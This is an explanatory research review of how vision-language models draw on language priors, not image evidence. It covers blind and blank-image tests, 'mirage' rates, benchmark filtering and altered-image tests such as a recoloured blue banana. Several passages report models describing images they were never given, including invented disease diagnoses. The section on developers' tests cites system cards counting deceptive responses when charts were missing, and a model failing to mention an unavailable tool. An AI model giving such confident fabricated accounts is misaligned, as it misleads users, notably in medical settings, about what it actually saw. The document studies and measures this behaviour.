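# Separating language-model priors from perceptual evidence in the descriptions of multimodal AI systems

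## How an image becomes a description, and three things to test

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and writes text. People use these models to caption photographs, read charts and answer questions about medical scans. Most combine two neural networks, a vision encoder that turns a picture into a set of vectors (lists of numbers) and a language model trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. The language model supplies grammar, general knowledge and expectations about what pictures usually contain. A fluent, detailed description can come from those expectations as easily as from the picture. Here *language prior* means what the model would write from the text and its training, without the image, and *perceptual evidence* means information in the model that comes from the input image.

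A model shown a photograph of a banana recoloured blue may still answer "yellow" when asked what colour the banana is. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) started from this case in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*. They asked whether information about the blue colour never reached the language model, or reached it but was overridden by the expectation that bananas are yellow.

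### From pixels to words

Suppose we give the banana picture, at 896 by 896 pixels, to a model from Alibaba's downloadable Qwen3-VL family. The vision encoder cuts the picture into 3,136 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, 56 across and 56 down. In the standard design, described in *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), the encoder flattens each patch into a list of numbers and multiplies it by a learned matrix to get a vector. Layers of self-attention, which mixes information between positions, then refine these vectors, so the vector for a patch of blue peel also carries some information about the whole fruit.

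The connector, a small network, then fits the encoder's output to the language model's input. In Qwen3-VL, it compresses each two-by-two block of vectors into one (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). That leaves 784 vectors, the count *VTCBench* (2025) gives for a picture of this size. These vectors, called image tokens, enter the language model alongside the vectors for the words of the question, and the model's layers process the whole sequence together. Qwen3-VL also passes features from three depths of the encoder through separate connectors and adds them to the states of the language model's first three layers.

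At the end of the sequence the language model holds a vector h, from which the next word has to come. The language head, a matrix W with one row for every word in the vocabulary, turns h into one score per word, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. (Strictly, the vocabulary consists of words and fragments of words.) In the notation of *Vision Inference Former* (2026), slightly simplified:

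p(next word | earlier words, image, question) = softmax(W h)

The system samples a word from this distribution or picks the most likely one, adds it to the text, and repeats, without later comparing the word with the image.

Training does not compare them directly either. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is calculated only on the text. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes masking the image tokens out of the loss as the usual practice. Training therefore improves the connector, and the encoder if developers train it too, only by making their output more useful for predicting the accompanying text.

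Some developers call their models "natively multimodal", a phrase that covers several designs. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) reserves it for models trained from scratch on images and text at once, with no pretrained encoder or language model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) applies it to a family of models, most of which have a frozen vision encoder. The 12-billion-parameter model has no encoder and turns patches of 48 by 48 pixels into image tokens with a single matrix multiplication. Other models, such as Chameleon, first convert the picture into discrete codes.

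In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained several of these designs on the same data with equal computing budgets. In one comparison, a model with an encoder averaged 44.4% on visual question answering and an encoder-free model averaged 39.0%, while their scores on text benchmarks were close. All the designs they compared learn by predicting text, so native training gives no reason to expect the language prior to disappear. An encoder-free model has no encoder output to inspect. In theirs, the image tokens kept changing through layers 4 to 13 of the shared network, so an investigator asking what the encoder represented would have to examine those layers instead.

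### Why the output can ignore the image

A vision-language model estimates p(words | image, question). Without a picture, the same network still yields p(words | question), and that distribution is often sharp already, with nearly all its probability on one answer. Information theory puts a ceiling on what the picture can then contribute. The average saving in loss from using the image is the mutual information between answer and image, which cannot exceed the uncertainty (entropy) that the question leaves open:

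I(answer; image | question) ≤ H(answer | question)

If 95 of every 100 bananas in the training data are yellow and the other five are green, the uncertainty about a banana's colour is 0.29 bits, compared with 3.32 bits for a choice among ten equally common colours. Training then puts little pressure on the model to use the pixels of the peel, and all of it is pressure to recognise the green ones.

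*When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this sharpness directly. Each model was given a sentence with a blank and guessed the missing word from the text alone. The score was the probability of that guess divided by the sum of its probability and that of the correct word, so a score near 1 means that the text made the guess much more likely than the correct word. The models then completed the sentences with the picture available. Across 2,839 items, all five models tended to give fewer correct completions when the score was higher.

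In longer answers, most words depend little on the image when the model writes them. *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) compared next-word predictions with and without the image on geometry problems and found that 3.2% of the tokens in the reasoning accounted for 74.1% of the total difference. Both runs kept the earlier words fixed, which hides some of the image's influence. For example, once the model has written "blue", it can mention the colour again without the image.

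Calling a blue banana "yellow" is a real error, but models usually name the colour shown when asked colour questions of this kind. The blue banana comes from a set of recoloured objects that Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) built for *Pixels Versus Priors*. When asked for the colour of "this" object, the three models they tested named the altered colour 82 to 84% of the time, compared with 82 to 87% accuracy on unaltered pictures. Most errors were near misses, such as gold for orange.

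### Three questions about one description

People often treat three questions about an image description as one. The first is whether the description is true of the image, which can be checked by looking at the picture. The second is whether it depends on the image, meaning it would change if someone removed or replaced the picture and left the text alone. Checking this requires running the model again. The third is whether it reflects what the vision encoder represented, which requires access to the model's internal states.

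A description can be true without depending on the image. A model that correctly calls an ordinary banana "yellow" might have written the same word with no picture at all. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with spatial questions. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to choose whether one object was above or below another, it was right 58.5% of the time with the photograph and 59.6% with a plain grey rectangle in its place. It favoured "above" and correctly identified about 99% of the pairs where that was the right answer, but those correct answers came from the prior. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a text-only model trained on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, although it could not receive images.

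A model's answers can depend on the picture and still be wrong. On front-or-behind questions, where guessing gives 50%, the model that Liao and colleagues studied scored 31.4% with the picture and 45.1% with the grey rectangle, so the picture made its answers worse. Users also don't always want answers to depend more on the picture. When Golovanevsky and colleagues showed models a recoloured object and asked what colour *most* such objects are, accuracy fell from 84–87% to 38–47%, because the models often named the colour in the picture.

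An encoder can pass on the colour of a blue banana even when the model goes on to favour "yellow". Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read one property from a model's internal states, to look for the object's colour inside the language models of ten systems. A tenth of the way through the layers, the probes already scored above 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their confidence was about the same whether the model went on to favour "yellow" or "blue". The picture reaches the language model only through the encoder, so the encoder must have passed the colour on.

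Nooralahzadeh and colleagues combined the probe with three other tools common in this field. The logit lens applies the language head to an intermediate state to see which words score highest at that point. Activation patching copies internal states from one run into another, here from a yellow-banana run into a blue-banana run, to see whether the output changes. Steering adds a chosen direction to the internal states to push the output one way. They also report that the visual word had the higher final score of the two words compared on 58 to 96% of the recoloured pictures, depending on the model. A third word can still outscore both, so this figure does not measure how often the answer was right.

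A description can also match what the vision encoder represents and still be false. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, converted pictures of 708 kinds of object to greyscale and trained probes on five vision encoders, with no language model attached. The probes recovered the object's usual colour 40 to 44% of the time, against 14% for always naming the most common colour. The best result came from DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text, so the link between a banana's shape and yellow can form without a language model. Three complete vision-language models, asked the colour of the object in these grey pictures, answered "grey" for only 15 to 23% of the objects. If one of them calls a grey banana yellow, the answer is false, but it agrees with something the encoder represented and may well depend on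 the picture, since a plum in its place could bring "purple". Blaming the language prior alone would therefore be a mistake. But a probe shows only that the information is present in the encoder, so the yellow in the answer could still have come from the language model.

### Kinds of failure

When an upload fails or the user forgets to attach an image, the model sometimes describes one anyway. Asadi and colleagues call a confident description of a missing image a "mirage". They distinguish it from hallucination, in which the task's premise is sound but the model adds unfounded detail. Every leading model they tested produced mirages, on more than 60% of questions on average, and the models described details such as licence plates, expiry dates and melanomas.

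Invented detail is the more familiar fault. The model has the picture and most of its description fits, but it adds a fork beside the plate because forks often appear with plates. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) compares each word's probability given the clean picture with its probability given a picture almost hidden by noise. Some words become more probable when noise hides the picture, as we would expect if the context supplied them.

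In the blue-banana case, the prior overrides evidence that contradicts it. How often this happens varies widely with the task. For *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), researchers added a leg to pictures of birds and mammals and asked five leading models of the time to count the legs. Average accuracy was 2.12%, compared with the 80-odd per cent that smaller models reached on colour. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) found the same kind of error. Wrong answers about altered pictures often matched the usual answer exactly, and placing the original picture next to the altered one did not reliably help.

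Wording can also override visual evidence, even when nothing in the picture is unusual. In an example from Fang and colleagues, women play soccer and men play volleyball on a beach. Asked to complete "Some women are playing __ on the beach", the model writes "volleyball", the word it would have chosen from the sentence alone. When four models kept a wrong text-only guess like this, they still confirmed 64 to 93% of the time that the correct item (here, soccer) was in the picture. The models may have perceived the evidence and then discarded it, but a habit of agreeing probably explains part of the result. The correct reply to those questions was "yes", and on companion questions whose correct reply was "no", the same models were right only 16 to 30% of the time.

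The front-or-behind errors differ from the others because the model uses the visual evidence but reverses it. When Liao and colleagues reworded the question as "closer" or "farther", accuracy stayed below chance, so a misunderstanding of the words is unlikely. The reversal appeared in the more capable of the fourteen models they tested, and within model families it emerged as the models got larger. A test that measures only whether the image affects the answer would miss these errors.

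### Early history, 2015 to 2023

Well before the present architecture existed, researchers noticed that systems could answer questions about pictures without looking at them. *Ask Your Neurons* (2015) compares a system trained to answer questions about indoor photographs with a version trained to ignore the photographs. The full system scored 19.43% and the blind one 17.15%, while people guessing without the pictures scored 7.86%. *Exploring Models and Data for Image Question Answering* (2015) also reports "blind" baselines and gives an early example similar to the blue banana: a system asked about a white bird in a blue sky may answer "white" because blue birds are rarer. By 2017 the weakness was prominent enough that Goyal and colleagues, in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, rebuilt a leading benchmark to address it. They paired each question with two similar pictures that call for different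 answers, so that a system could not get both right from the question alone.

Researchers then turned to objects that captions mention but pictures lack. CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares the objects in a caption with a list of what the picture contains and measures the share that are absent. POPE, from Li and colleagues in 2023, replaces the free caption with yes-or-no questions about whether particular objects are present, including some about absent objects that commonly appear alongside the real ones. Researchers still report POPE scores, and in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the leading combinations of encoder and language model score between about 85 and 92%. Both measures check only which objects are present, so neither penalizes a model for calling a blue banana yellow.

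## Testing with the image missing, blank or mismatched

An investigator can test whether an answer depends on the image by removing the image and asking the same question again. The test needs no access to the model's internal states, so it works on commercial models that outsiders can only query through an API. The results are easy to misread, mostly because removing the image changes more than the evidence available to the model.

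### Running the test

An investigator asks the model questions with known answers, each with its own picture and then again with the picture removed or replaced. Everything else stays the same, including the wording, the required answer format, the amount of reasoning the model may do and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's question). This can be difficult. Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5 at high reasoning effort with images but at medium effort without them, because some runs without images never finished at the high setting. They checked a few datasets and found no significant difference in accuracy between the two settings.

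Models also choose words partly at random, so an answer can change between two runs with the same picture. Running the original picture twice gives a baseline. If 10% of answers change between those two runs and 12% change when the investigator swaps the picture, the swap had almost no effect.

Investigators score accuracy without the image, which measures how often the text alone leads to correct answers. They also score the mirage rate, which measures how often the model answers confidently without objecting that anything is missing. A model that refuses every question scores zero on both, even if it could have guessed well from the text.

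### What to put in place of the picture

When the image is removed, the input contains no image tokens and the model receives an ordinary text request, as it would after a failed upload. This test isolates the language prior if the model answers as though it had an image, but some developers now train their models to point out that the image is missing.

A blank picture, usually plain grey or black, keeps the image tokens in place, so the input has its normal layout. It also works with software that requires an image with every visual question. But ordinary training data rarely include uniform pictures, and a model can recognise one without considering the question. Random noise has the same weaknesses, and it may put the vision encoder into states that no photograph produces.

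Scrambling means cutting the picture into tiles and shuffling them. This destroys the layout but keeps the colours and textures, which makes it useful for questions about shape or position. It works poorly for questions about colour, because a model can still detect blue in the shuffled pieces of a blue banana.

A mismatched image is a real picture of the right kind that belongs to a different question, such as another patient's chest X-ray. It looks normal until the model compares it with the question. If a model treats missing or blank images as errors, its answers in those tests reflect both the loss of evidence and its reaction to an abnormal input. A mismatched image removes most of that reaction, which makes it the fairest comparison for such a model.

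The result depends a good deal on what replaces the picture. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) asked models each of 1,000 questions four times: with the right picture, a black one, a wrong one from the same field and a wrong one from another field. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as released, produced mirages on 74% of the black pictures, 38% of the wrong pictures from the same field and 24% of those from another field. The automated judge in this experiment read a caption of the picture the model had received and did not count an accurate description of a wrong picture as a mirage, which partly explains the lower rates for wrong pictures.

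A mismatched image contains evidence for its own answer, so a model that relies entirely on the picture can score worse than it would by guessing from the text. Counting changed answers is therefore better than counting wrong ones, but it is still a weak test on yes-or-no questions, because the substitute will often support the same answer as the original. People also find responses to mismatched images hard to judge. Two annotators labelling responses for Ahmed and colleagues disagreed on 46 of 140 responses to wrong pictures from the same field, compared with 13 of 140 responses to blank pictures.

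### Phantom-0 and the mirage rate

Asadi and colleagues used the simplest version of the test, with no image. Their benchmark, Phantom-0, has 200 open questions, ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, handwriting and satellite views. They sent each question as plain text, with no system prompt and no hint that an image was missing. They added "Answer based on the image" to questions that a reader could take as general knowledge, such as "What phase is the moon in?" They used GPT-5 to flag responses that mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, and counted all the others as mirages.

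The average rates above 60% come from this set-up, which was used to test models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. When the researchers asked which celestial object appeared in a picture they had not supplied, GPT-4.1 named Saturn, Gemini 3 Pro named Mars and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the Moon, each with supporting visual details. Gemini 3 Pro also reported counting 98 people in a crowd, again without an image.

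The researchers then added an instruction of a kind common in evaluations: "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." Most models now produced mirages 90 to 100% of the time. A line saying there was one attachment also raised the rates. Consumer apps had flagged missing pictures more often than the APIs, but with this line they behaved much like the APIs.

A mirage rate depends on both the model and the prompt. Ahmed and colleagues found that an instruction to answer directly raised the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 45% to 90%, averaged over blank and wrong pictures. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) tests models on unrelated, blank and noisy pictures. Its basic prompt asks for no explanation and, for questions with options, only the letter. A single letter cannot express doubt, so a judge that looks for doubt will count it as a mirage. With such a prompt and judge, the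 rate mostly measures how strictly a model follows format instructions.

Automated judges also make errors. Ahmed and colleagues compared two of them with human labels on 420 responses. Both judges found about 96% of the real mirages. Human labels confirmed about 60% of the mirages flagged by the caption-reading judge and 48% of those flagged by the other judge, which received only the response and used the template from Phantom-0 with a smaller model. Some of that gap comes from responses that accurately describe a wrong picture. Such responses cannot occur on Phantom-0, so its rates probably contain fewer false alarms.

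### Why the invented diagnoses lean towards disease

In one experiment, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe an image and give a final diagnosis. They repeated this 200 times, with different random seeds, for each of five image types: a skin mole, an electrocardiogram (ECG), a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. "Normal" and the category for refusals and empty responses were among the most frequent single answers, but diseases taken together were considerably more common. They included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs treatment within hours.

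Ahmed and colleagues offer an explanation. Ordinary training never includes a question whose picture is missing, so the training loss places no constraint on what the model does in that case. They suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the pictures v that its training data make likely for the question:

p(answer | question, no image) ≈ Σ p(answer | question, v) × p(v | question)

Medical pictures enter collections because they show something noteworthy, so the average picture leans towards disease. This account fits the results, but it relies on an assumption about the model's behaviour. The prompts were also a simpler influence, since every one stated that there was one attachment and asked for a "final diagnosis". Such prompts measure how often a model invents disease when software wrongly reports an attachment. A user who forgets to attach a photograph might get a different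 mix of answers.

### How much accuracy remains

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six public benchmarks with and without the images and computed a "mirage score":

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

The models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average. Scores for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, with medical benchmarks near the top of that range.

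This ratio counts lucky guesses as retained ability. Take a test with four options per question, on which a model scores 80% with the pictures and 62% without. The ratio is 62 ÷ 80, or 0.78. Random guessing would earn 25%, and both scores include that share, so a fairer ratio subtracts it from each:

(62 − 25) ÷ (80 − 25) = 37 ÷ 55 = 0.67

The correction assumes that the model either can answer a question correctly or picks an option at random. On that assumption, it can answer 73% of the questions correctly with the pictures and 49% without them, and dividing 49 by 73 again gives 0.67. If one option is correct more often than the rest, the right baseline is the score from always choosing that option.

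Correcting for chance matters more when questions have fewer options. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, supplied 430 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that scored 80% on these with the images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 0.63 but a corrected ratio of zero. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 43.9% without images and 65.5% with them. The correction lowers its ratio from 0.67 to 0.52, so it kept about half of its above-chance performance without the images.

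Asadi and colleagues report that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the extra accuracy that images added, but some counts elsewhere in the paper contradict this. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of 1,042 questions (32%) correctly without images and 68.8% with them, a gain of 37 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, the gain was also slightly larger than the score without images. The broad finding still stands, because much of the accuracy remains when the images are removed.

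The wording of the request also affects these scores. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, GPT-5.1 did better without the warning in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two. The researchers infer that a model in "mirage mode" draws on hidden patterns in the questions that it does not use when openly guessing. That is possible, but the evidence is a drop in one model's accuracy, and the added instruction also asked for a written reason, which could itself have changed the answers. Benchmark builders often look for questions that need no image by asking a model to guess, and the results are firmer evidence that this check misses some of them.

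Naming the benchmark in the prompt also raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on the two benchmarks where the researchers tried it. This is probably because the model had learned patterns in those question sets during training, or because its training data included some of the questions.

The text-only model that beat radiologists and the leading multimodal models on chest X-ray questions shows how strong such regularities can be. Asadi and colleagues built it by training Qwen2.5-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from a benchmark called ReXVQA, with the X-rays removed. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before the benchmark, so its original training probably did not include the test questions. The comparison with radiologists was still uneven, because the model had trained on questions in the benchmark's style and the radiologists had not. The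 model's success exposes a flaw in the benchmark but does not show whether the leading models used the X-rays.

### Answering blind is different from ignoring the image

A model that answers accurately without images may still use them when it has them. A doctor might guess pneumonia from a description of fever and cough and then confirm it on the X-ray. The diagnosis would have been the same without the X-ray, although the doctor did look at it. Similarly, when a model describes an ordinary banana as yellow, both its language prior and the image may support the description.

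Totals also don't show how the pictures affect individual questions. In the four-option example, a model got 80 of 100 questions right with pictures and 62 without. Between 42 and 62 questions must have been right both times, so the pictures may have corrected as few as 18 answers and spoiled none, or corrected as many as 38 and spoiled 20. The model would depend on its pictures far more in the second case, but its mirage score would be the same in both. Investigators should therefore publish results for each question.

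How much the image adds also depends heavily on the questions. The benchmark from Ahmed and colleagues covers ten fields, including pathology, documents and video frames, and having the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points, depending on the field.

A small medical study shows that a drop in accuracy is also easy to misread. Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, chose 60 questions from an Italian state exam for doctors that they judged to need the image. They replaced each image with a blank placeholder and ran every model ten times. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, rounded to whole numbers.

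| Model | Real image | Blank image | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2% (75–92) | 55.3% (44–67) | 27.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.0% (81–95) | 79.5% (70–89) | 8.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8% (74–92) | 77.2% (67–88) | 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.7% (74–93) | 81.3% (72–91) | 2.4 |

Felizzi and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's large drop as a sign that it had the strongest visual grounding of the four models, but they also report that the drop came largely from refusals to answer. Refusing is the right response to a blank placeholder, and it shows that GPT-4o detected the problem, but not that it relies more on a real ECG than the other models do. A mismatched ECG would have made the comparison more informative, because GPT-4o would have been less likely to refuse.

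With 60 questions, the intervals are wide. A drop of 2.4 points is between one and two questions, and only GPT-4o has intervals that do not overlap. The other models' drops could still be real, because both columns use the same questions and a paired comparison would be more sensitive. But the data are not enough to rank GPT-5-mini, Claude and Gemini by how much they rely on images.

The models' written explanations are more informative than the totals. When a blank image replaced an ECG, GPT-5-mini described a slow heartbeat with the atria beating faster than the ventricles. It chose the correct diagnosis, complete heart block, probably by inferring it from the case description. Gemini 2.0 Flash had correctly identified a pair of brain scans when it could see them, but without them it invented their brightness patterns and got the answer wrong. A reader who saw only the text could not tell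 which explanation to distrust, or that both were fabricated.

### Filtering benchmarks with B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure, B-Clean, for deleting benchmark questions that models can answer without the image. Each model in a comparison first answers the whole benchmark without images. The researchers then delete every question that any of the models got right, and test all the models, with images, on the rest. They can also train a text-only model on the benchmark's training set and the deleted questions, and delete any remaining questions that it can answer.

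They applied the procedure, without the optional step, to three benchmarks and three models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro). It removed about three quarters of the questions from each benchmark, leaving 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro. Accuracy was usually lower on the remaining questions. GPT-5.1 fell from 65.5% to 41.1% on MedXpertQA-MM and from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA.

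Some questions are removed only because a model guessed correctly. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions, even if the text contained no clues. Real models tend to make similar guesses, so the true share is lower, but it is not small. Asking each question several times with the options reordered, and deleting only those that a model gets right more often than chance would explain, would remove fewer questions by accident.

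The filter also deletes questions on which images clearly helped. By the published figures, Gemini 3 Pro answered about 717 MicroVQA questions correctly with images, and only about 56 of those were among the 240 the filter kept. It therefore answered about 661 of the deleted questions correctly with images, compared with 335 without them. So on at least 326 deleted questions, it was right with the image and wrong without it. The filter deleted those questions because another model had answered them correctly without the image.

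The remaining questions are a skewed sample, because all three models answered every one of them wrongly from the text. On many of them the text presumably favors a wrong option, so a model has to overcome its prior to answer correctly. That makes the test hard and useful, but GPT-5.1's score of 15%, below the 20% expected from random guessing, doesn't show how well it reads microscope images in general. The researchers warn against treating the scores as absolute, but stress that the ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks. Those changes involve GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ended up about five questions apart on one benchmark and ten on the other, so they may be due to chance.

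### Are there two kinds of mirage?

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mirage Probes* that models produce mirages in two ways. In the first, which they call "textual biases", the model answers from the text alone and adds visual language afterwards. In the second, "spurious images", it forms something like a false picture in its internal states and answers from that. The difference would matter in practice, because removing giveaway questions from training and test data might fix the first kind but not the second.

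Their method compares each model's response with the image to its response without it. The researchers labelled the response given with the image "mirage-like" when both responses gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" when the response without the image contained an objection or expressed uncertainty. They discarded the cases in between. They also had GPT-4o mini reword each question four times, and looked for pairs in which responses to the same image and nearly the same question had opposite labels. Then they trained linear probes to predict the label from the model's internal states while the image was present.

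On these pairs, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, a simple probe averaged 72% for a small model, Ovis2.5-2B, and 61% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model. Probes that used the difference between the two items in a pair reached 92% and 77%. The labels were easiest to predict on VQA-RAD, whose short questions contain few clues, and harder to predict on benchmarks with long descriptive questions. Ben-Levi and colleagues interpret this contrast as a sign of two mechanisms, with false pictures more common when the text contains fewer clues.

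The abstract presents the two kinds as a finding, but the introduction calls them a hypothesis and leaves the causal test to later work. The evidence supports the more cautious wording. A response is labelled "mirage-like" if it matches the one the model gives without the image, but a model that read the image correctly would also produce a match whenever the text pointed to the right answer. The opposite label depends entirely on whether the model objected when the image was missing. The probes may therefore be detecting features of a question's wording that make a model more or less likely to object. Word counts in the responses predicted the labels less well than the paired probes did, which rules out only the simplest version of this explanation.

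The researchers also found no trace of the labels in the vision encoder. This was inevitable for pairs that share an image, because in the standard design the encoder processes the picture before the question comes in, so its output is identical for both members of a pair. If false pictures exist, they must form later, inside the language model. Confirming that they exist would require changing the supposed false picture there and checking whether the answer also changes.

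### Developers' own tests

OpenAI ran its own missing-image test by removing all the charts from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the reasoning model o3 gave deceptive responses 87% of the time, and its successor, GPT-5 Thinking, did so 9% of the time. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Thinking on requests with missing content and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do the task.

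The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, reports the test results under two sets of rules because some prompts contained strict formatting instructions such as "Only output an integer".

| Model | Missing-image rate | What OpenAI counted |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87% | deceptive responses |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 9% | deceptive responses |
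| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34% under lenient and strict rules | attempts to answer |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 54% lenient, 89% strict | attempts to answer |

The two cards describe the measure differently, so part of the rise from 9% to 34% may come from that difference. For example, a response that guesses but admits the chart is missing could count as an attempt without counting as deceptive. The comparison between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 is more reliable because both figures come from the same card. OpenAI attributes part of the increase to GPT-5.2 following format rules more strictly, and the figures support this, since its rate drops by 35 points when the rules are lenient. But strict formatting does not explain why the rate under lenient rules still rose by 20 points from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2.

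Later cards measure deception in other ways. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates it from a sample of ordinary user conversations. The same card reports that, in text conversations about health, the model was worse at asking for context when information might be missing. The forecasts in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also rely on past conversations, excluding those with images. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the section on deceiving users has two tests, one on coding and one in which the model needs a search tool that is unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. That is encouraging, since a missing tool and a missing image both require a model to admit that it lacks an input. But progress with tools is a poor guide to progress with images. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the deception rate on missing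 charts rose while the rate on a test of broken browsing tools barely changed (9.4% and 9.1%).

Outside researchers have published comparable figures for Anthropic's and Google's models. Asadi and colleagues found high mirage rates in the Claude and Gemini models they tested, and noted that the newest version of a model sometimes had a higher rate than older ones. Among models that anyone can download, larger ones seem to have lower rates. Ahmed and colleagues measured rates of 45%, 39% and 28% for Qwen2.5-VL models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters.

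The behaviour did not decline steadily up to the end of 2025. It fell sharply when OpenAI trained against it, but the rate rose again between two later models. GPT-5.2 Thinking is the newest model with a missing-image figure in the cards discussed here, so whether the models of 2026 do better is unknown. Anyone who depends on one of them can easily check by sending a few dozen of their own questions without the attachment, with their usual system prompt and format rules.

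## Testing with an altered image

A more direct test than removing the picture is to change a fact in it, ask the same question and check whether the answer changes. Researchers use the term "counterfactual image" for a picture altered to make the usual answer wrong, such as the blue banana.

### Scoring in pairs

The strictest version of the test uses two pictures that differ in one detail. The investigator asks the same question about both and gives credit only if both answers are right. Suppose a test contains 100 pictures of yellow bananas and a copy of each with the banana recolored blue. A model that always answers "yellow" gets half of the 200 pictures right but none of the 100 pairs. A model that picks at random between "yellow" and "blue" also averages 50% on single pictures, but only 25% on pairs.

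In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) paired 197 ordinary pictures with copies altered to change the correct count, for example by giving an ostrich a third leg. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary pictures and 6 of the altered ones. Its accuracy across all the pictures was 37%, but it got both pictures right in at most 6 pairs, or 3%. In 131 of the 138 pairs where it counted the ordinary picture correctly, it gave the same number for the altered copy.

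Investigators can also record whether a wrong answer is the usual one. On the counting questions in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, GPT-5 was right on 93.2% of original pictures and 15.1% of altered ones. It gave the usual count for 84.5% of the altered pictures and another wrong number for 0.4%. Poor counting in general would have produced more varied mistakes. But these figures do not show whether the model failed to see the change or saw it and overrode it, because either would lead it to give the usual count.

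The original pictures are a necessary baseline. On medical pictures in the same study, GPT-5 scored 31.5% on the altered versions, but it also scored only 60.8% on the originals, so some of its failures probably had little to do with the alteration. On industrial pictures it did better on the altered versions (85.1%) than on the originals (72.6%). Pairing also guards against a bias towards reporting something odd, since a model with that bias would fail the pair on the original picture.

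### How researchers make the pictures

Recolouring a photograph comes closest to changing only one fact about it. For the set that contains the blue banana, Golovanevsky and colleagues looked for objects whose colour people agree on. They started from a survey in which people listed the attributes of common things, and kept an object if at least 30% of respondents named the same colour. GPT-4o helped them extend the list to 622 objects. They searched for a photograph of each object on a white background and asked a vision-language model, LLaVA-NeXT, what colours the object might be. They chose the new colour from the five least likely common colours, excluding any close to the original, such as orange for a red object. Finally, they outlined the object with a segmentation tool and shifted its hue, leaving texture and shading unchanged.

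This produced 575 colour pairs. Another 877 pairs reverse the usual sizes of two objects, for example by showing a fly larger than a strawberry. The researchers placed the resized objects along a dashed line so that a model could not attribute the difference in size to distance. The three models they tested correctly chose the larger object in 82 to 94% of the altered pictures.

A model may score higher on an object cut out on white than on one in a cluttered photograph, because the cutout is easy to inspect and nothing around it suggests the usual answer. *Vision Language Models are Biased*, the study of animals with an extra leg, found that masking the background raised accuracy by 21 points.

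To make those animals, the researchers asked o4-mini for 100 well-known species. Gemini 2.0 Flash drew each one from the side and then added a leg. The researchers inspected the images and kept 91 in which the extra leg was clearly visible. For flags and game boards, they used code to add or remove a star, stripe or row without changing anything else. Five models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every question about 66 unaltered pictures correctly. Across all seven topics in the altered set, which also included logos and optical illusions, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers would have been right for the unaltered version.

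Some oddities are hard to edit into a photograph, so researchers generate the whole picture. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, wrote 300 questions and gave each one three pictures. One picture fits the usual answer and the other two contradict it, like a football shaped like a ring. They set three conditions, simplified here:

P(usual answer | question) is high

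P(unusual answer | question) is low

P(unusual answer | question, image) is high

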